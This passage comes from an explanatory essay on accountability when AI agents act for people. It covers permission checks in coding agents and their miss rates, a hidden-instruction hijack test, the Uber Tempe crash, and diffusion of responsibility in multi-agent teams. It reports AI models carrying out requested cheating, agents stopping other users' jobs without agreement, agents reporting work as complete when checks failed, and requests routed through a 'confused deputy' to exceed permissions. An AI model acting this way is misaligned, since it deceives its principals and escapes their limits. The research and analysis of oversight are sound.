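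| Actions outside the user's authorisation in an independent test | 33% of 24 |

The last figure comes from *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026). Two competing products, Codex and Qwen Code, stopped only 8% and 20% of such actions. As in Anthropic's own test, the checks had trouble judging what the user had agreed to. Using a stronger model as the checker didn't solve the problem. In Claude Code, it missed fewer of these actions only because it refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a reason to block.

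Claude Code's check worked much better with a written statement of what the user had authorised. It missed 8% of the unauthorised actions instead of 67%, and wrongly blocked 2% of the permitted ones instead of 42%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people can help by setting limits at the start. A user who can't reliably judge the agent's two-hundredth command may still be able to say beforehand that it can tidy only her own files.

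Another objection is that an AI model may miss the same problems as the agent it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more similar when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models used as judges give higher scores to answers from models similar to themselves. This objection is relevant to Claude Code, which uses one Anthropic model to check another.

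Shared blind spots limit what a company gains by adding more checks. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action 1% of the time. If their blind spots are identical, that rises to 10%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of models that judged the same claims. At that correlation, both checks would miss about 3.3% of harmful actions. The second check would still catch about two thirds of what the first missed, compared with nine tenths if their errors were independent.

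In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, so they provided little of the independent judgment expected of them. A person who knows the business may do better on refunds, where the missing information is often not technical.

A flaw in an automated check also affects every customer at once, and an attacker can search for it. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. However, the testers had optimised their attacks against an older Claude model, and a determined attacker would target the current one.

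If an automated check lets the $5,000 refund through, the finance director has no approver to question. The people who chose and configured the check can still explain why they thought it was good enough. Their explanation may be more informative than one from a clerk who approved the payment without reading it, but nobody will have considered this customer's case.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

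The existing evidence compares an automated check with people working under poor conditions, so supporters of human approval can fairly ask for a comparison with people working under good conditions. A retailer or software company could run this comparison on real work, with an independent research group choosing the harmful actions and publishing the results.

The company would randomly assign its teams to one of four arrangements:

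1. People approve every action, as they do now.
2. People approve only consequential actions, with the improvements that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.
3. An automated check decides alone.
4. The check decides first, and people with the improved design review the consequential actions it allows.

The researchers would plant several kinds of harmful action at random times and make sure that none could take effect. Some would be obviously dangerous, some would exceed what the user had authorised, and some would be harmful only in combination. The researchers would include some of these actions in plans too. They would record how much loss each arrangement prevented, how many harmless actions it blocked, and how much time it took. The trial should last at least several months and end with a period in which people work unaided, to see whether their skills have declined.

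The experiment needs about 70 harmful actions in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a catch rate of 14% from one of 34%. The fourth arrangement requires more, because there the comparison depends on how many of the harmful actions that the automated check misses are caught by people. If the check misses 11%, it takes about 640 planted actions to produce 70 misses.

The company should decide beforehand what it will do with the answer. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, similarly proposed testing human oversight under the AI Act and not relying on it where it fails to prevent harm or makes matters worse. Green would go further by requiring public agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. If people with a better approval screen caught a third of what the check missed, the retailer would have good reason to keep them reviewing its largest refunds.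 If they caught 5%, as Anthropic's testers did, it should probably spend the money on making refunds easier to reverse.

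## Does naming a responsible person improve care or only move the blame?

Even if clerks catch few of the refund agent's errors, the retailer may want one person to answer for them. Supporters of this approach expect it to make that person more careful. A clerk who knows that the finance director will ask her about the $5,000 refund has a reason to read the order, and to complain if her screen leaves out the return record. If five people share the job, each can assume that somebody else has checked. This concern fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to make each task one person's responsibility.

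The opposite view is that naming a person mostly gives the company someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human takes the blame for a system she could barely control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had signaled a valve to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, and the operators took much of the blame.

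Which view is right depends on how many more errors the person can catch by being careful. Suppose the clerk loses a $500 bonus whenever a $5,000 error gets past her. If careful reading raises her chance of catching it from 10% to 40%, reading carefully is worth $150 to her each time such an error arrives. If she has 29 seconds per request and careful reading raises her chance only to 11%, it is worth $5. Doubling the penalty makes that $10. With so little time, the threat barely affects how she works, but she still loses the bonus 89% of the time when such an error arrives.

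A penalty can also make the responsible person careful in the wrong way. If nobody asks her about the honest customers she turns away, her safest choice is to refuse anything unusual.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't assign legal blame.

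The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that wasn't moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
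| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and then predicted that it would travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognised an emergency, and held off braking for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
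| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer |

The software tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without correctly predicting her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

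Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the wait began. Full braking could stop it in about 21 metres, ignoring the fraction of a second brakes take to build up force. The car hit her at 39 mph, but immediate hard braking would have stopped it in time or greatly reduced its speed.

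Volvo had fitted the car with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated its system with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

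Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed she hadn't used it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided her or reduced the impact.

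Uber's managers had made this kind of inattention more likely. About five months earlier, they had removed the second operator from each car so they could run more cars. They rarely watched the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators. The few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 still found 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Nine lost their jobs and the other nine received more training. The group had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

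### Who answered for it

In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The case had gone to a neighbouring county because of a potential conflict of interest, according to Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Shepardson and Somerville's *Uber not criminally liable in fatal 2018 Arizona self-driving crash* (2019) reports that the prosecutor also recommended that the police investigate Vasquez, the backup driver, further. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

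The NTSB's findings make it possible to separate what each party controlled from what it did wrong:

| Party | What it could control | What it did wrong | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | The brakes and steering, at any moment | Watched her phone instead of the road | A criminal conviction and probation |
| Uber | The software, Volvo's braking system, the number of operators and the checks on them | Assessed risks poorly, oversaw its operators badly and did little about complacency | No criminal charge, a settlement with Herzberg's family, and suspension of its testing in Arizona |
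| Arizona | The conditions for testing on its roads | Had no approval process that focused on safety | Two recommendations from the NTSB, which aren't binding |
| Herzberg | Where and when she crossed | Crossed illegally, with her judgement possibly impaired by drugs | Her death |

Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She couldn't fix the software or bring back the second operator, but she could have put the phone away and braked. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing causes. If the outcome was unjust, it was less because she was blamed than because so little blame reached the people who decided how the car would brake and how many operators would watch it.

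*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal's commentary on the case, asks whether anyone could reasonably have responded instantly. Nobody could have responded to an alarm that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. But Vasquez's task was to watch the road without waiting for an alarm, which gave her much longer to respond.

The case also gives little support for naming a responsible person and doing nothing more. Vasquez was the only operator in the car, and company policy made using a phone grounds for dismissal. She had never been in trouble for it, and she had received a performance award in the last quarter of 2017. Nobody watched the recordings, so they had no more effect on her than an unread log has on a refund clerk.

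Uber's later changes went well beyond reminding operators of their responsibility. It put the second operator back, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. A new camera system alerted both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. If a hazard appears at a random moment, an operator who looks down 34% of the time has a 34% chance of missing its start. With two equally distracted operators whose glances are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is about 12%. (Sitting next to a colleague would probably also discourage anyone from watching television.)

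### What people must expect to explain

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether people rely less on a machine when they expect to justify themselves. Students carried out a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem or gave wrong advice. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer unreported problems and followed wrong advice less often than those who expected no questions. Making students answer for narrower parts of the job, such as speed, didn't have the same benefit.

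This is some evidence for naming an owner, and it also indicates what the owner should answer for. A refund clerk is likely to read cases more carefully if her manager asks each week how she decided three difficult ones, and may read them less carefully if the manager asks why the queue was long on Tuesday.

The result was weaker among professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they were accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

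Pilots are used to answering for their flights, so an experimenter's extra instruction may have added little. The researchers found the link between feeling accountable and checking only afterwards, by comparing pilots who also differed in other ways. Careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so the link doesn't show that companies should cultivate an inner sense of responsibility.

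*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that people accept more responsibility for a bad outcome when their partner is an AI system than when it is a colleague. In its first experiment, 302 people imagined approving loans with an AI system or a colleague, so the results may not apply to real lending. If the proposal is right, an overseer may feel responsible for mistakes she had little chance to prevent, and her employer may readily agree that she is.

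Some failures to correct a machine deserve more blame than others. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a machine without looking at readily available evidence against it from people who follow it after seeing that evidence. The first, which the article calls weak automation bias, is plausibly negligent. A clerk who never opens the return record fits this description if she had time to open it. The second is harder to judge. A clerk who sees no record of a returned parcel may still approve the refund because the agent is right 98% of the time and the warehouse often updates its records late. Her decision could be reasonable even if the parcel was never returned.

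### What delegation does to honesty

A named owner can also avoid responsibility by being vague. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. A person who rolled a 2 and reported a 6 therefore earned four cents by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had a program do it and gave it one of three kinds of instruction:

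| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if it is a 2, report a 2" | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that the last two methods let people profit from a lie without having to state it explicitly. The results were almost the same in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate.

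The 15% figure needs some caution because the dial had seven settings and only the most accurate one counted as honest. People who chose at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time, and a participant who moved the dial one notch may not have thought of it as lying. Still, Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, so the method of counting doesn't fully explain the result.

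A manager who tells a refund agent to "keep refund costs down" is much like someone who turns the dial towards profit. She never tells it to refuse valid claims, and if it refuses them, she can say, perhaps truthfully, that she didn't know. Naming her as the owner will do little to improve care unless the company also keeps a record of her instructions and asks her which methods she ruled out.

The experiments also show that a company can lose a subordinate who might refuse to cheat when it replaces a person with software. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task they didn't ask for significantly more from machines than from people, and in a second task, about declaring income for tax, the difference was small. But people carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for complete dishonesty, although refusing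 cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

Those models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. In the experiments, explicitly prohibiting misreporting at the end of the user's instructions worked best, and better than general reminders about honesty. This supports setting limits in advance, but somebody has to think of each prohibition, whereas many of the human delegates refused without one.

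### Workers who explain decisions they didn't make

Some people have to answer for software without having given it any instructions. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used, and found three arrangements:

- In healthcare, the system acted as an assistant. It suggested a diagnosis or flagged something on a scan, and the doctor decided. One radiologist said, "We make the final call".
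- In finance, it acted as an arbiter. The system approved or refused a loan, and a banker had to explain the decision to the customer.
- In management, it acted as a manager. It scheduled shifts, for example, or made recommendations that everybody expected the worker to follow.

Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases in which a worker remains accountable for a decision that the system now partly or wholly makes. The clearest example is the bankers, who, like the lender in the SCHUFA case, had to give disappointed customers a result that somebody else's software had calculated. They needed reasons to pass on and alternatives to offer. The doctors needed help checking the system's suggestions, and workers whose shifts the software set needed a way to challenge its patterns over time.

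If colleagues treat following a recommendation as normal, a worker who formally has the last word may still have to justify departing from it but not following it. An employer could reduce this pressure by asking for reasons in a sample of both kinds of decision.

With only 16 interviews, the study can't establish how common these arrangements are. It also can't fully separate the role of the software from the type of work, because all five finance workers used automated loan decisions and all six healthcare workers were doctors.

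### The responsibility gap

So far, somebody has always been in a position to prevent the harm, even if others received the blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with machines that learn, there may be nobody. The argument has three steps:

1. It's fair to hold a person responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she can predict it well enough and has some control over it.
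2. A machine that learns changes its behaviour as it works, so in some cases neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it does.
3. In those cases, it isn't fair to hold either of them responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or face a gap that its usual ideas of responsibility can't fill.

A common reply is that responsibility traces back to the decision to delegate. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she could have decided not to drink before driving. Similarly, a manager who lets an unpredictable agent make payments has chosen to accept the unpredictability. On this view, she is responsible if she could have foreseen large mistaken payments and capped them, even if she didn't foresee that the agent would misread a bulk order on a particular Tuesday.

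This reply covers many of the mistakes discussed here, but not all. Suppose a manager tests an agent thoroughly, caps its payments and watches the results, and the agent still causes a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Tracing the harm leads back to a sensible decision, and it would be unfair to blame her for it. The company can still owe the victim an explanation and compensation. The remaining gap is moral, and some victims may be dissatisfied that nobody deserves their anger.

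Tempe was different because engineers could explain and change the design choice that made the software repeatedly discard Herzberg's path. In Uber's own simulation, a version from six months later recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a soldier who pressed a button whenever a computer prompted him would count as in control. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with two conditions.

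The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. A refund agent meets this condition if it stops paying when the facts change in a way its owners would care about, such as when a returned parcel contains stones instead of the product.

The second condition, tracing, is that the outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. A manager who signed for the refund agent without knowing that it handles bulk orders poorly doesn't meet this condition, even if her name is on the form.

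Uber's car failed the first condition badly. Everyone involved wanted it to avoid people wherever they crossed, but its behaviour depended on whether the software had labelled the person correctly. Whether it met the second condition is less clear. Vasquez knew what her job was and had learned about the system's limits in training. It's harder to find anyone at Uber who understood the combined risk of a delayed brake, a disabled backup and a lone operator, since nobody there had the full-time job of assessing it.

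These conditions don't require a person to approve each action, and an agent with well-chosen limits and an informed owner may satisfy both. Having a hurried clerk approve every refund may not satisfy either one. The conditions are demanding and rather abstract, so a company needs something it can check for a particular person in a particular job.

### When blame is fair

Blaming someone for an outcome assumes that she could reasonably have done something to prevent it. To do so, she must have been able to find out that something was wrong, to work out what it meant, and to act before it was too late. That gives four requirements:

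| Requirement | Vasquez | A clerk who reviews 1,000 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A clear view of the road, but no useful warning from the software | Enough only if the screen shows the order and the return record |
| Time | Two to four seconds, if she was watching | 29 seconds per request, which is too little for a difficult case |
| Competence | Three weeks of training and 73 earlier drives on the route | Enough if she knows how returns work and where the agent tends to fail |
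| Power to refuse or stop | Could brake or steer at any moment | Enough only if she can refuse a payment without getting into trouble for slowing the queue |

All four have to be present in the same case. If each is present in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four are present in about 66%.

Vasquez had all four, so it was fair to blame her for watching television. Suppose instead that another operator had watched the road attentively for two hours and then glanced at the tablet, as Uber required operators to do when something unusual happened. If Herzberg had stepped out during that glance, the operator might have had no time to respond, and it would have been unfair to blame them for her death.

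Competence also has to be defined by what a trained person can sustain for a whole shift. According to the NTSB, research consistently finds that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. An employer that relies on hours of unbroken attention is asking for something most people can't provide, even if it clearly names who is responsible.

The retailer would do better to name two people, each responsible for different things. The clerk answers for how she handled the cases she had a fair chance to judge. The manager answers for deciding how many cases she gets, what her screen shows and whether the agent keeps running, and needs the budget and authority to change those conditions. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act similarly separates the duties of the person in the car from those of the company.

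Before deciding whether to blame the clerk for one mistake, the manager also needs to know how well other people do her job. The manager can measure this with planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend. If the clerk catches two in ten and her colleagues catch nine, she should explain the difference, but if they all catch two, the manager should explain the low rate. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved the dangerous command, so a company that dismissed one of them for it would have been punishing that person for doing what most people did.

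## What happens to accountability when work is divided among many agents?

A clerk and her manager can divide responsibility for a refund agent fairly easily because they work for the same company and one program makes the decision. But the retailer may instead split the work among three programs. The first summarises the customer's message, the second compares the summary with the refund policy, and the third pays. Suppose the first leaves out that this was a bulk order, so the second applies the ordinary policy and requests a $5,000 refund, which the third pays.

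Everyone involved has a decent excuse. One team built the first agent to write short summaries. The second agent applied the policy correctly to the facts it had, and the third agent's job did not include questioning refunds. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. Unlike in Matthias's responsibility gap, where nobody could have predicted the harm, several people here could have predicted and prevented it.

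Some failures have no faulty step. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that interacting agents can produce behaviour that none of them shows alone. A court can still hold the retailer as a whole responsible, but the retailer then has to work out what to repair.

### Why nobody pays for the check

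Suppose a final check costs $30 and removes a 2% chance of paying out $5,000 by mistake, an expected loss of $100. A sole owner would make the check and be $70 better off on average. But if four companies each run part of the process and split any losses equally, each bears only $25 of the expected loss. A company that made the check would spend $30 to save itself $25, so none of them does it, even though the check would leave the group $70 better off on average.

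*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analysed this kind of free riding. In its model, team members can observe only the team's total output, not each other's effort (explained in Border's 2004 lecture notes, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*). If the four companies could see whether the check took place, each could contribute $7.50 and save $25. But if they can't, whichever company takes the money can skip the check, and 98% of the time nothing will go wrong. The problem gets worse as the team grows, because with ten companies, none would pay more than $10 for a check worth $100 to the group.

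Holmstrom's remedy requires an outsider who can impose penalties that add up to more than the loss. If each company owes the full $5,000 after a mistake, each has $100 at stake and a reason to make the check. The four then pay $20,000 for a $5,000 loss. The extra $15,000 has to leave the team, because returning it to the companies would reduce each one's penalty to the original $1,250. This gives the outsider an awkward financial interest in mistakes. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, also found that the remedy doesn't generally work if the members dislike risk. He examined a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one member when the result is bad.

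It is simpler to have one company do the check and bear the whole loss, provided it can see enough of the process to check properly.

A software agent bears no share of the loss, so it has no financial reason to skip the check. But the calculation does apply to the companies that run the agents, because they decide how much computing and staff time to spend on checking. The information problem also remains, because a finance director who sees only the mistaken payment can't tell which of three agents caused it.

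### Teams of software agents compared with one

Teams of agents can also check less than a single agent would because developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent assigned one part of a job may leave the rest alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, including 28 patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

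No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost within $1,000. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. Staying within $1,000 allows treatment for only 14, half of those with sepsis. The results therefore show which goal the agents put first.

Either a single agent did all the work, or a project-manager agent divided it into eight parts and gave each to a separate coding agent. The coding agents couldn't message each other. Teams caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than single agents did, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview (a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients), about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the other two models.

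In a second task, the agents had to recommend news articles that would attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A company therefore can't rely on single-agent tests to predict what a team will do, or assume that a more capable model will solve the problem.

To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had another AI model read the records of each run. The model checked whether any agent had tried the assembled program on real data, and whether any had noticed that the program left sepsis patients untreated. If one had noticed, the model recorded whether an agent tried to fix the problem, left it to another agent, argued that it didn't need fixing, or ignored it. In ordinary teams, an agent noticed the harm in only about 27% of sepsis runs.

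Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Adjusting for testing, noticing and attempted repairs reduced the gap to 4 points. This suggests that most of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, but the researchers didn't control those three behaviours, so they can't be sure of the cause. On the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap.

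Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to make the teams safer. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team:

| Change | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all the agents | +12 points | +4 points |
| A safety specification, which the project manager writes and shares | +15 points | +5 points |
| One coding agent as safety lead, with power to change anyone's work | +26 points | +2 points |
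| Safety lead and specification together | +32 points | +9 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | +24 points | +12 points |

The combination was the most reliable. Group chat had inconsistent effects. On the sepsis task, it helped Mythos Preview by 54 points but made Opus 4.6 slightly worse. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw didn't reliably help either, and giving one agent that job worked better than giving it to all eight.

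The researchers also had teams write consulting proposals, some for dubious clients such as one trying to get around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, an AI judge rated the teams' proposals as less ethical than a single agent's, but rated them as more ethical than the single agent's when the team had an independent ethics lead.

These results cover only Claude models and tasks with a built-in conflict between goals. The single agent isn't better in every respect, since a program that treats more patients also spends more. The safety lead was also software, so appointing it improved the work but made nobody accountable, and a person still has to answer for how the team was set up.

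### One agent for each person

The agents in those teams shared a goal. When agents work for different people, even one that serves its own user well can leave the group worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a coordinator. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some other models' agents were too active, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without agreement several times a night.

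A second setting was a fully booked clinic, where each urgent patient needed an appointment that day. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70% of cases and the coordinator in 85%. In 80% of the teams' failures, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, but the patient still had no appointment. This is close to the problem of many hands, because no agent acted even though one could have.

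The best remedy depended on the setting. For the computing budget, adding a lead agent improved the results at every team size. At the clinic, clearer instructions worked better than a coordinator, raising Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%. The instructions included a ban on passing urgent patients to alternatives such as a waiting list.

In a third setting, agents placed group orders and bookings, often before reading a message about what one user needed. Allowing only a lead agent to check out fixed 47% of the failed Opus 5 runs, barely more than rerunning them unchanged (46%). Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73%.

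Most of these scores measure what the group achieves, so an agent that defends one researcher's low-value job counts as a failure. They therefore miss a drawback of a shared coordinator, which is that this researcher might reasonably prefer an agent that answers only to her.

### One instruction, two agents

Many of these failures happen when one agent passes work or information to another. Suppose a manager tells the retailer's coordinating agent to process the day's refunds for damaged items. She limits each refund to $500 and wants refunds on bulk orders held until the warehouse confirms the return. The coordinating agent gives the work to a payment agent.

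| What can get lost | What the manager intended | What reaches the payment agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Hold bulk orders until the warehouse confirms the return | "Warehouse confirmation still to come" | It treats the missing confirmation as a detail |
| Permission | No refund above $500 | A $5,000 request from a trusted program | It pays, because its own login has no limit |
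| Duty to report | Tell her about anything the agents couldn't check | Nothing | It reports that all the refunds are complete |

Tomašev and colleagues explain why the second agent may not object. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions that people follow without thinking critically. For current AI systems, safety training and standing instructions set this range, and the model complies with anything that doesn't clearly break a rule. Each agent in a long chain can therefore pass on a slightly distorted request. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question or refer to a person.

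Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured how intent gets lost when one agent hands work to another. In their simulated office tasks, a first agent correctly identified that an action needed an approval nobody had given. A second agent then received a handover note and chose what to do. When the note stated the requirement directly, the second agent never took the forbidden action. When the note left the approval for someone further down the chain to sort out, the requirement lost its force in 77% of cases, and the second agent requested the forbidden action in 61%.

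With one set of 64 notes, nearly all defective, agents requested the forbidden action 85% of the time. That fell to zero when the researchers restored four facts to the notes: that the action must wait, what was missing, who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime. Instructing the second agent to check for authorisation cut the rate to 2%, but left the misleading note in place for the next reader. The rates would probably differ in a real office, since the researchers had told the second agent to treat mere caveats as no obstacle.

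Losses can add up over a long chain of handovers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that if each handover loses 3% of the original intent, five lose about 14% and ten about 26%. This assumes a fixed rate, but Sun and colleagues found that the loss depends heavily on how the handover note is written. Agents can also leave out ordinary details. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can build agents, coordinating agents running on Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each left a required field name out of their instructions in 4 of 18 builds.

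If the payment system recognises the payment agent's login but has no record of what the manager allowed, it can't check whether the manager permitted a payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the "transitive delegation problem". In the example, the coordinating agent has no authority to pay $5,000, but it gets the payment made by sending the request to a program that does. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a "confused deputy".

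When one agent delegates work to another, the duty to report problems back can be lost. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a search agent that couldn't open a World Bank page because the site barred automated visitors. It didn't report this, so the coordinating agent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. That wasted only time, but a payment agent that can't reach the warehouse's records and doesn't report it may cost the retailer $5,000.

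### Permissions that only narrow, and a record of each handover

One remedy is to prevent each agent from passing on more authority than it has. The manager might allow refunds of up to $500 each and $10,000 in total, for damaged items only, until six o'clock. The coordinating agent could then give the payment agent a smaller allowance, such as $2,000 for 40 named orders. The payment system would refuse the $5,000 refund however the request was worded.

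*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that authority can't grow along such a chain if the credential contains the actual limits and the system that receives it can check them. Agents that draw on the same allowance also need a shared running total. Otherwise, the coordinating agent could give five agents $10,000 each, and together they could spend $50,000 without any one of them exceeding the manager's limit.

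The checks can be fast, taking about 0.22 milliseconds per handover in one implementation, but current systems are incomplete. In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) attacked a prototype in 15 ways. It rejected 14, but the last showed that nothing in the prototype required authority to narrow as it passed between agents. In a separate test, an intermediary that held a shared key could rewrite the permissions and produce valid evidence for the new version. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) found no widely deployed system that fully solves the problem.

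Narrow permissions limit the size of a mistake, but they don't preserve the manager's intent. The payment agent can still send $100 to the wrong customer. An investigator therefore needs a record of each handover that shows who authorised what, which conditions applied and what the receiving agent reported. Each party should sign its entry with its own key so that an intermediary can't rewrite the manager's instruction. Reid and colleagues also recommend asking reviewers to reconstruct completed jobs from the records, which would show whether the records are good enough before anyone needs them in a dispute.

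### One owner for the whole chain

Somebody also has to answer for what the record shows. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes an agent's owner, who can shut it down, from the principal it acts for and the delegator that assigns it a task. The payment agent's owner might be a payments company, its principal the retailer, and its delegator another program. Ferreira argues that every agent needs an identifiable owner who can actually stop it.

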